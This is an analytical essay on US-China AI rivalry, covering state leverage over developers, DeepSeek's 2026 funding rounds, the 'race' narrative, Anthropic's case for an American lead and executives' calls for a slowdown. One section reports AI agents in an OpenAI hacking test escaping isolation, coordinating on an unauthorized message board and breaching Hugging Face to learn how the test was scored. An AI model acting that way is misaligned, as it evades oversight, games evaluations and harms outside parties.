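Chinese officials often promote domestic chips by changing what companies pay. The Ministry of Finance has proposed that government buyers treat domestic products as 20% cheaper when comparing bids. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that subsidies have reportedly halved the electricity bills of some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Such chips made up nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites, whereas Nvidia alone had more than 90% before 2023. American export controls probably caused much of this shift by keeping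 Nvidia's best chips out of China.

American officials rely more on purchases, licences and investigations. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That maximum equalled about 14% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, but about 1% in the same quarter of 2026. The money from defence contracts therefore gives the government less influence over Anthropic than it did a year ago.

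Export licences matter more, because they determine which foreign customers a company can serve. Nvidia has lost sales in China because of them, and Anthropic learned in June 2026 that officials could quickly cut off some of its users abroad.

Investigators can also require a company to provide information about its conduct. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios, and Anthropic said the investigation could lead to changes in how it designs its models. A subpoena only obliges a company to hand over information, but the company may also change its behavior to avoid penalties.

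Chinese officials can block an AI release more directly than American officials can, but the US government has more influence over the supply of advanced chips.

### DeepSeek's funding in 2026

DeepSeek's fundraising shows how these powers work in a single company. DeepSeek took no outside capital until June 2026 because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could pay for research with profits from the hedge fund High-Flyer. Gordon writes that the company may have needed investors mainly to keep its staff, since rivals were offering its researchers valuable stock options.

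Liang made the largest contribution, RMB 20 billion (almost $3 billion), to the round that closed in June. The first reports had suggested that the state was taking the lead. Lazarus wrote in May that a government fund for the chip industry was the main investor.

The terms were unusual. Gordon reports that commercial investors, including Tencent, CATL and the online retailer JD.com, agreed not to sell their shares for five years and received no voting rights. The state-owned National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and no such restriction on selling. A Chinese account of the deal, 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地*, reports that the other outside investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, in return for confidential financial information and priority in later funding rounds. These details come from unnamed people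 with knowledge of the deal, and DeepSeek has not published them.

The fund has little voting power on its own. It invested RMB 1 billion in a company valued at about RMB 338 billion, so it owns roughly 0.3% and cannot outvote Liang unless its shares carry unreported special powers. The exception matters more as a sign of the fund's rank, since Tencent invested ten times as much and got worse terms. It isn't clear whether officials demanded the better terms or Liang offered them to earn goodwill.

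People close to Liang say the lock-up was meant to screen out investors who wanted a quick exit, and DeepSeek's team also checked who was behind each investment fund. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang repeatedly told investors that the company would pursue AGI. Investors who accepted those conditions have little power to make DeepSeek put profit first. The five-year lock-up ends early if DeepSeek goes public, which Gordon says could happen as soon as the second quarter of 2027.

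A second round followed. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek told prospective investors in July that it was suspending the deal. By October it had raised RMB 105.5 billion (about $15.8 billion). That is more than the $10 billion to $11 billion a year that PitchBook had counted for all Chinese AI deals since 2024. The funding details come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as summarized in Chinese by 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

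| Investor | First round (June) | Second round (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | RMB 10 billion | RMB 10 billion |
| CATL and its chairman | RMB 5 billion | RMB 10 billion |
| National AI fund | RMB 1 billion | RMB 1 billion |
| All state investors | About 2% of the round | About 27% of the round |
| Total raised | More than RMB 50 billion | RMB 105.5 billion |

The state's contribution grew from about RMB 1 billion to about RMB 28 billion, mostly because state-owned companies joined in, including the phone operators China Mobile and China Telecom and the insurer China Life. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), registration records list both phone operators as members of the same partnership as Tencent, which holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. The phone operators therefore appear to have invested on much the same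 footing as commercial investors, without the direct stake that the national AI fund received in June.

State investors' share of the second round amounts to just under 5% of the company. That is too small to give them control, but enough to give state-owned companies a financial interest in its success. The investment also complicates the claim that Beijing has no interest in AGI. Chinese planners may care mostly about adoption, but state investors have put nearly RMB 30 billion into a company whose founder told them it was aiming for AGI.

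### Private money and state policy

Brookings researchers often contrast American AI, which private companies lead, with Chinese AI, which state policy directs. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how new technologies spread, argues that Chinese firms adopt AI only where it is profitable. If Ding is right, a change in profits should affect Chinese companies much as it affects American ones. If state policy drives Chinese companies instead, they might continue at a loss for as long as officials wanted.

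The contrast in funding holds better for the United States than for China. Chan reports that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, nearly five times the size of China's new national venture fund. But most of DeepSeek's money is private too. Across both funding rounds, 智东西 puts the state's share at about 19% and that of technology companies at about 42%. Alibaba, which has announced the largest AI investment plan of the Chinese companies discussed so far, is also a private company with shareholders.

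Past policy gives Ding some support. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium China, writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often with little regard for demand. Building the centres did not create enough demand to fill them, and the new Five-Year Plan contains measures to direct work to those that are underused. The plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach on state-funded projects. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy at Georgetown University, attributes this to a long-standing worry that state-funded researchers make discoveries that companies then fail to turn into products.

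In Sun's account, both views can be partly right. Sun argues that the Chinese state makes the choices it prefers cheaper, rather than telling firms which models to build or which chips to use, and firms then adopt those choices for commercial reasons. Z.ai adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the Five-Year Plan was final, because compatibility with Chinese hardware had in practice become a condition for winning large public contracts. Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips, and Sun credits subsidies with making its service more competitive. It is hard to tell from these examples how much Chinese policy mattered, because American export controls would have pushed both companies towards Chinese chips anyway.

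DeepSeek's purchases show the limits of such incentives. During the four months of its second funding round, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about RMB 15 million to RMB 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek doubled the size of the round, partly to cover rising chip costs. It would have had less reason to do so if it preferred subsidised Chinese chips.

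Chinese companies follow profit, but officials have a large influence on what is profitable. If Beijing ever agreed to slow frontier development, it could make a slowdown the cheaper choice by withholding subsidies, approval to list shares or permission to release models, much as it now rewards the use of Chinese chips. Washington could do some of this through export licences and contracts, but American developers have far more private money, so they could more easily ignore a lost subsidy.

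### Aims that don't depend on profit

If customers stopped paying for better models, much of the private spending would stop, but officials in both countries would still want AI for their armed forces. China's Five-Year Plan commits its military to "intelligentised" warfare, which Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, describes as a shift towards AI, unmanned systems and networked information. The plan also aims to make it easier for the military to adopt advanced civilian technology, so the work of companies such as DeepSeek could have military value even if it never made money.

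A military advantage is also harder to bargain over than revenue, because money can make up for a company's lost sales but not for a lost war. A defence ministry cares mostly about how its forces compare with the other side's, so it may accept a limit that applies equally to both forces and reject even a small one that applies only to its own.

In cyber operations, commercial and security aims are difficult to separate. A model that is good at finding and repairing faults in software is also useful for breaking into it. Developers in both countries are working hard to improve their models' coding because customers pay for it, and this also makes the models better at hacking. A limit on dangerous cyber abilities could therefore cost the companies some of their best-paid work. Intelligence agencies would still want those abilities even if the market for coding assistants collapsed.

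Security can also be a reason to cooperate. Chan warns that an attacker could divide a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company sees enough to stop it. Chan suggests that the two governments consider common safety protocols and a channel for sharing information about suspicious use. Each government would benefit even if it cared only about its own citizens, because they could be the victims.

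The Chinese government also wants AI for control at home, which is a separate purpose from military use. In the AI Plus document, the State Council calls for AI in public security "early warning" and in identifying and managing information online. Chinese officials would want these tools even if the rivalry with the United States ended. Most of this work doesn't need the most capable models, so a slowdown in frontier development would hinder it little. But officials might object to an agreement that let foreign inspectors into the data centres where such systems run.

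Taiwan is the most serious case, because a war there would involve the chip supply as well as armed forces. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, while the United States sells it weapons. Taiwan is also home to TSMC, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. American officials have already stopped Huawei from using TSMC's factories. Military planners on both sides who expect a conflict over Taiwan have reason to want better AI for drones, intelligence and cyberattacks, even if it earns little money. Either government could accept limits on the AI that companies sell and still refuse limits on the AI it would use in such a war.

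## Who gains from saying there is a race?

American AI companies often tell officials that the country is in a race with China. Critics think they do this out of self-interest. A company that wants public money, lighter rules or permission to build is more likely to get it if the alternative seems to be a Chinese victory. If the critics are right, lobbying has made the two countries' aims look more opposed than they are, and an agreement to slow down might be easier to reach than the companies suggest.

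People use the word "race" for two claims. One is that companies and governments in both countries compete over AI, which hardly anyone disputes. The other is that China is trying to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before the United States does, and that whoever succeeds first will dominate the other permanently. The critics mostly attack this stronger claim. Companies often don't make clear which one they mean.

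### What companies have used the argument for

The lobbying goes back to 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation that draws on a longer research paper. That year OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

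In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook testified to the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of his users' data. He warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) points out that his notes for the hearing also said breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government.

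Defence contractors had the most direct interest in saying there is a race. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022 and that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Officials already worried about China might have bought these products anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that the companies' warnings led to the contracts.

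Others used the argument against safety rules. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main objection was that it covered only the largest models, so the warnings about China may not have been decisive.

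OpenAI applied the race argument most widely in its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, from building data centres faster to using more AI in government. It also cited competition with China as a reason to let developers train models on copyrighted work. OpenAI and Google both asked the federal government to override state AI laws, and Google said this would protect national security.

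Companies have since put money into elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political action committee (a fund for influencing elections), in August 2025. By spring 2026 it had raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta created two committees of its own and funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran similar warnings about China on Facebook and television.

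These cases are good evidence that companies find the argument useful, but not that they disbelieve it. The only testimony of insincerity concerns Altman's 2017 pitch, and it is one official's opinion.

### Is the stronger claim an American invention?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also worked on the research behind Transformer's investigation, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this passage and agree that China does not appear to be racing, at least in public. They think some people who warn of a race probably believe in it, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. They compare the technology industry's lobbying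 with earlier cases in which groups that had inside knowledge and a stake in tougher policies exaggerated a foreign threat.

The "fiction" in Ó hÉigeartaigh's title concerns what China is doing now. He accepts that superintelligence could matter as much as the story suggests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage from his paper on the assumptions behind the stronger claim, including that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep or extend its lead indefinitely. He calls it plausible that AI will eventually reach such a point.

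The best evidence for his view is that the Chinese government has not pooled the country's compute, which, as Transformer points out, a serious state effort to build AGI would require. It has also left DeepSeek, the country's best-known developer, to pay several times the foreign price for Nvidia servers, which a government running a crash programme would probably not do.

It is no longer accurate to say that only Americans are investing heavily in AGI. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Z.ai had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Such comparisons have become less convincing since DeepSeek, whose founder wants to build AGI, raised more than $13 billion in a single round, partly from state-owned companies. That round is still small compared with American spending, and wanting to build AGI is not the same as wanting to dominate the world with it.

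### Anthropic's case for staying ahead

The fullest case for the opposing view is Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026). Its argument rests on only two premises: that AI will soon be extremely powerful, and that the Chinese Communist Party can use whatever Chinese companies build. It does not depend on China wanting superintelligence. Anthropic expects a continuing contest and warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, although it uses the word itself.

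Anthropic is most concerned about repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, which has limited how much they could control. AI could do much of this work. The Chinese state already uses facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang, and it exports such technology to other governments.

China's armed forces also buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A Chinese developer could therefore add to the country's military power while thinking only about its customers. Anthropic illustrates the stakes with its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026 that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company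 had built such a model first, the Chinese state would have had it first and could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

Anthropic also argues that a large American lead would make AI safer. When competitors are only a few months apart, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers take fewer precautions, since only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. It says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and expects the talks to go better if the United States is well ahead.

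The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. American developers are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing because their AI helps build its successors. In the other, Washington has not acted and Chinese models are almost as good as American ones. Beijing has quickly deployed them at home and sells them cheaply abroad.

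The argument about repression and military power is strong because it relies on what the Chinese state already does. The argument about safety is weaker because, although a lead over China gives American developers more time, they also compete with each other. Even if DeepSeek were far behind, OpenAI could hardly delay a model for a year if Anthropic and Google were about to release theirs.

### Ding's reply

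Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, responded to Anthropic in an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compares the company's confidence to religious dogma and disputes seven of its assumptions.

| What Anthropic assumes, according to Ding | Ding's answer |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI will arrive within two years, so the contest will be decided by then | He has heard that AGI is two years away since 2017 |
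| Armies and economies will adopt new abilities almost at once | Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread |
| With equally good models, China would put them to use faster | Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate |
| Either democracies lead or authoritarian AI prevails | Other outcomes are more likely, and American companies already build on Chinese models |
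| The Chinese state would get first access to a model like Mythos | There is some truth in this, but the relevant Chinese law is ambiguous |
| Chinese developers depend on distillation | Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, so it is a poor judge of copying |
| A close contest makes developers less careful | A large American lead may not make AI safer, and tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation |

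Some of these answers are stronger than others. The answer about pirated books concerns Anthropic's character, not whether Chinese developers rely on distillation. The complaint about dates is partly unfair. Ding notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027 and that the company now says 2028. But Anthropic wrote that it expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier forecast.

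Ding's best point is that technologies spread slowly. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, including electricity, which changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. AI has shown signs of the same problem. When three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand, they spent every Friday for a time cleaning up poor work by the AI and had to reorganize their jobs around supervising it. A whole army or economy would need much longer to adjust. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, Ding argues, the case for chip controls weakens, because China would have time to build its own chip industry in response.

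A commenter on Ding's post objected that he does not take seriously the possibility that AI will improve massively within a short time. Ding mentions only briefly that AI might improve itself and spread faster than earlier technologies. This is his main disagreement with Anthropic. AI might do much of the work of fitting itself into an organization, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. If AI can do this, the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide to how fast it will spread.

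Some uses of AI also don't require an army or an economy to reorganize. A small team with a good enough model can search for flaws in software, as the month of Firefox repairs showed. Ding may well be right about factories and logistics while Anthropic is right about cyberattacks. If so, there is reason to worry about a Chinese lead in a few dangerous abilities, but not to treat a general lead in AI as decisive.

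In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that any lead would last. When OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret. But competitors knew from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Unless each improvement makes the next one much easier, Arbel and Tokson expect self-improving AI to follow the same pattern, because chips and electricity would limit the leader while others caught up.

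### Does profit explain who says what?

If profit motives shape what companies say about China, companies with different businesses should want different policies, as Nvidia and Anthropic do. Nvidia would like to sell more chips in China. It calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic buys chips and sells access to models. It wants tighter controls, which would hold back Chinese developers that compete for its customers and might leave more chips for American buyers.

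Both companies present their preferred policy as the way to beat China. The Trump administration has leaned towards Nvidia's. David Sacks, formerly the White House's leading AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Phenomenal World (2025) links this policy change to business leaders who could make no more money from hardware restrictions and began to look abroad for profit.

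Anthropic's decision in September 2025 to stop selling to companies under Chinese control is harder to explain by profit, because it meant giving up paying customers. The decision is some evidence that Anthropic believes what it says about China, though it may have had commercial benefits too. It gave Chinese developers fewer ways to distil Claude and made Anthropic more credible to the officials it was asking for stricter rules.

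Profit explains even less about why people with nothing to sell say there is a race. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, Yujia He and Richard Heeks (2025) reviewed academic and policy writing and found that talk of an AI cold war came largely from state actors and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

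Companies and officials do influence each other. In 2021 a government commission under Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. But Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about global catastrophes, backed some of the think tanks that shaped President Biden's chip controls. The foundation, under a new name, is now Transformer's main funder. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, and Transformer criticises both companies.

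A claim can be true even if the speaker profits from making it. The profit motive mainly affects how much others can learn from the claim. OpenAI would benefit from warning about China whether Chinese developers were three months behind or three years, so its warnings are almost no evidence of how close they are. Test scores, chip purchases and investment are better evidence because OpenAI doesn't control them. They show that Chinese developers are close behind and that some of them want to build AGI, but not that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first.

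### The same argument in China

Chinese officials also talk about AI as a contest. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, gives several examples. In 2018 President Xi Jinping called on China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing the progress of others. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the party newspaper *People's Daily* in 2025 that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers. All three statements are about ordinary rivalry, and none mentions superintelligence or a permanent victory.

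Rivalry may also have led to looser rules. China's July 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept strict controls on content. Scholars whom Abiri cites see this partly as a way to help Chinese companies compete. The evidence is thin, as he acknowledges, because outsiders have to guess officials' motives from public statements and successive drafts. A government worried about economic growth could have made the same changes without thinking about the United States.

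Some Chinese companies use the rivalry to attract customers, as Z.ai did when it presented GLM-5.2 as protection against sudden American cut-offs. Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because officials who fear dependence on America favor Chinese chips in public purchasing.

Chinese companies also stand to gain from what they say about chips. Executives at leading Chinese developers say that export controls hurt them badly, and Anthropic treats this as confirmation that the controls work. But these executives want to buy American chips, so they have reason to stress the shortage. Chinese officials and state media want Washington to give up on the controls, so they are the most likely to call the controls futile.

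Chinese companies have fewer public occasions to lobby. American companies testify at hearings, publish their comments on government plans and pay for advertisements, and journalists can count how often they mention China. Beijing holds no comparable hearings, and if a Chinese executive privately asked a ministry for money to catch up with OpenAI, outsiders would have no way to find out. Some of the imbalance that Ó hÉigeartaigh describes may therefore arise because American lobbying is more visible.

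### How the argument weakens regulation

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win at AI. He thinks it rests on three assumptions: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that the lead makes a country safer than the rules would have.

He rejects all three. He notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. Even if those percentages understate the gap, a lead of a few months is hardly lasting. His argument that good rules help innovation is weaker, because much of the research concerns environmental regulation, where a car maker, for example, has years to adapt to a new emissions standard. On security, he argues that deregulation makes everyone more vulnerable, since dangerous abilities soon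 spread to rivals and criminals.

The race argument is politically powerful because it turns an ordinary question about costs and benefits into one about national survival. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of AI that imperfectly follows human intentions, according to Arbel and Tokson. Legislators who accept this reasoning will reject even a cheap precaution if it might cause delay. If Chinese officials reason the same way, each government will use the other's loose rules to justify its own, a pattern Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation".

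The race argument does not always succeed. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned in 2025 that the United States would lose to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it never became law. An administration committed to dominance can also ask for some precautions, as the White House did when it obtained safety commitments from companies in September 2026.

### How a false belief can come true

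Suppose China is not trying to reach superintelligence first, but American officials think it is. They hurry their developers, put AI into more weapons and restrict chip sales. Chinese officials can see these actions but can't be sure of the motive. They may reasonably conclude that the United States wants to dominate them and respond by paying for domestic chips and stronger models. American officials then take the Chinese response as proof that they were right. This can happen even if everyone involved is honest and rational. Arbel and Tokson describe it as a security dilemma, the international relations term for a situation in which each state's defensive measures look threatening to the other.

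Belief in a race also weakens the people who might stop it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. In Washington, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for urging cooperation on AI at a panel with two Chinese scientists.

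Researchers have worried about this effect for years. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a 2018 paper, which Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, on the risks of talking about a race even if none exists. By October 2026, such talk still did not seem to have fully created a race. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip rules, which would be unlikely if it were determined to win. But they warn that China may feel forced to race if the American claim of a race takes hold.

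The Chinese state money that went into DeepSeek in 2026 could be an early sign of a race between the two governments, or simply support for a successful domestic company. If the governments end up racing, showing that the original fear was exaggerated will no longer help much, because each will be reacting to what the other is really doing.

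## What do companies and officials in each country say about AI's dangers?

Many of the American executives who want the United States to stay ahead of China also warn that AI could escape human control. Chinese executives say this in public less often. These statements may not show how worried either group is, because people can keep quiet about a danger that worries them, and people who sell a product can gain by exaggerating its power. Their actual views matter for coordination because Chinese executives would have little reason to join a slowdown if they were indifferent to the danger.

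### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents that should have been working in isolation. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hajdari described the breach as an attempt to cheat on the test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how OpenAI scored the test, and less for the answers.

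The employees petitioned for a slower pace about a week after news of the breach. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response to the attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had tried to defend itself against the breach with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The team used an open Chinese model instead. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Delangue fears powerful AI less than he fears a few companies and countries controlling it.

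### American companies and their employees

Anthropic had called for a slowdown before the breach. In *When AI Builds Itself*, published on 4 June, it warned that AI systems might be designing and training their own successors within two years. As evidence, it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, up from less than 10% before early 2025. It also cited METR's finding that the length of tasks leading models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every four months.

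These figures come from Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a critical analysis by researchers in Shanghai. The paper also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called Anthropic's report a "bait and switch". Marcus objected that the evidence showed faster programming under human supervision, which is very different from AI that improves itself.

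Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", but it did not offer to stop by itself. It said that well-funded developers in several countries would have to act under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. Five days later it released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

More AI executives called for a slowdown in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that leading developers must slow down. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, replied "Dario is right" within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*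 (2026).

Amodei and Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that AI had become a threat to global security, and they asked governments to write common rules. Altman also said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg points out that this weakens the industry's usual argument that no company can escape the race.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg publicly disagreed with Amodei and Altman in an NBC News interview the same week. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, also disagrees. He argues that current language models lack the understanding of the physical world that AGI would need, and that physical limits would slow any self-improvement.

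Some employees give stronger warnings than their employers. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic, he wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, wrote in support of Coxon. Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He thinks Anthropic is doing its best but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

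### Officials

President Trump has mostly rejected these warnings. On 24 September, hours before meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that he also called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

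Xi sounded closer to the American executives than Trump did. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

Chinese officials use "control" in a broader sense than Amodei does. Lee, who works at an American think tank, argues that Americans mainly debate safety against speed, while Chinese officials debate control against speed. The officials want companies and ministries to adopt AI quickly, but they also want the Communist Party to keep control of information and public order. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who promises safe AI may be thinking of censorship, of keeping AI under human control, or of both.

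In a September essay, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, listed six kinds of AI risk, putting political security first. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to sharpen social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He called for stronger party leadership, tighter management of online information and more domestic technology, but did not call for slower AI development.

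Other Chinese authorities do write about machines escaping control. The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September, explicitly includes that risk, as did the first in 2024. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) also reports that officials plan legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's main economic planning agency, said that no single company, industry or country could deal with AI safety alone.

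But Beijing objected strongly when an American company proposed the terms. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun rebuked Amodei two days after his essay appeared, and the ministry dismissed the idea of a slowdown as "fearmongering". Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, notes that Amodei had described AI development as a contest between democratic and authoritarian governments. That framing was unlikely to encourage an authoritarian government to cooperate. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, says in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't accept a pause shaped by American companies.

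Trump said that restraint would help China, while *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that American companies wanted restraint to protect their dominance of the market. They can't both be right about the same slowdown, but Trump could be right if only the United States slowed down, and *Global Times* could be right if only China did.

### Scientists and founders

Scientists in the two countries disagree less than their governments do. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, wrote about extreme AI risks with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in 2024. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2026), whose advisory panel includes a representative China nominated. The panel gave only technical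 feedback, so its members did not commit their governments to any policy.

Chinese researchers have also built their own institutions, including the China AI Safety and Development Association (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the association held the event's first plenary session on AI safety. During the session, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Concordia AI is a Beijing organization that promotes AI safety, so it has some reason to emphasize such events.

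Lee thinks the Chinese experts who worry most about frontier AI have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

Among company founders, Tang Jie of Z.ai has come closest to the American warnings. He said recently that self-improving AI will require international cooperation to make it safe "for all the world". Z.ai is working towards this kind of AI, so Tang, like Amodei, is asking for cooperation on a danger that his own company is helping to create. Lee finds, though, that Chinese companies generally say little in public about their safety work.

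Chinese employees would probably find it harder to organize a petition like the one in July, because the Chinese authorities restrict collective protest. The American signatories addressed their own government, and the press reported the petition widely. In 2025 a group of Chinese legal scholars included whistleblower protection in a draft AI law, according to *AI Safety in China #20*, a Concordia AI newsletter, but the draft was only an expert proposal.

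### Public opinion

Surveys have found the Chinese public much more positive about AI than the American public. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country's population as a whole. The survey also predates the events of 2026.

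The Ipsos question is about everyday products. Someone can find a chatbot useful and still think a future system could be catastrophic, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people support a slowdown.

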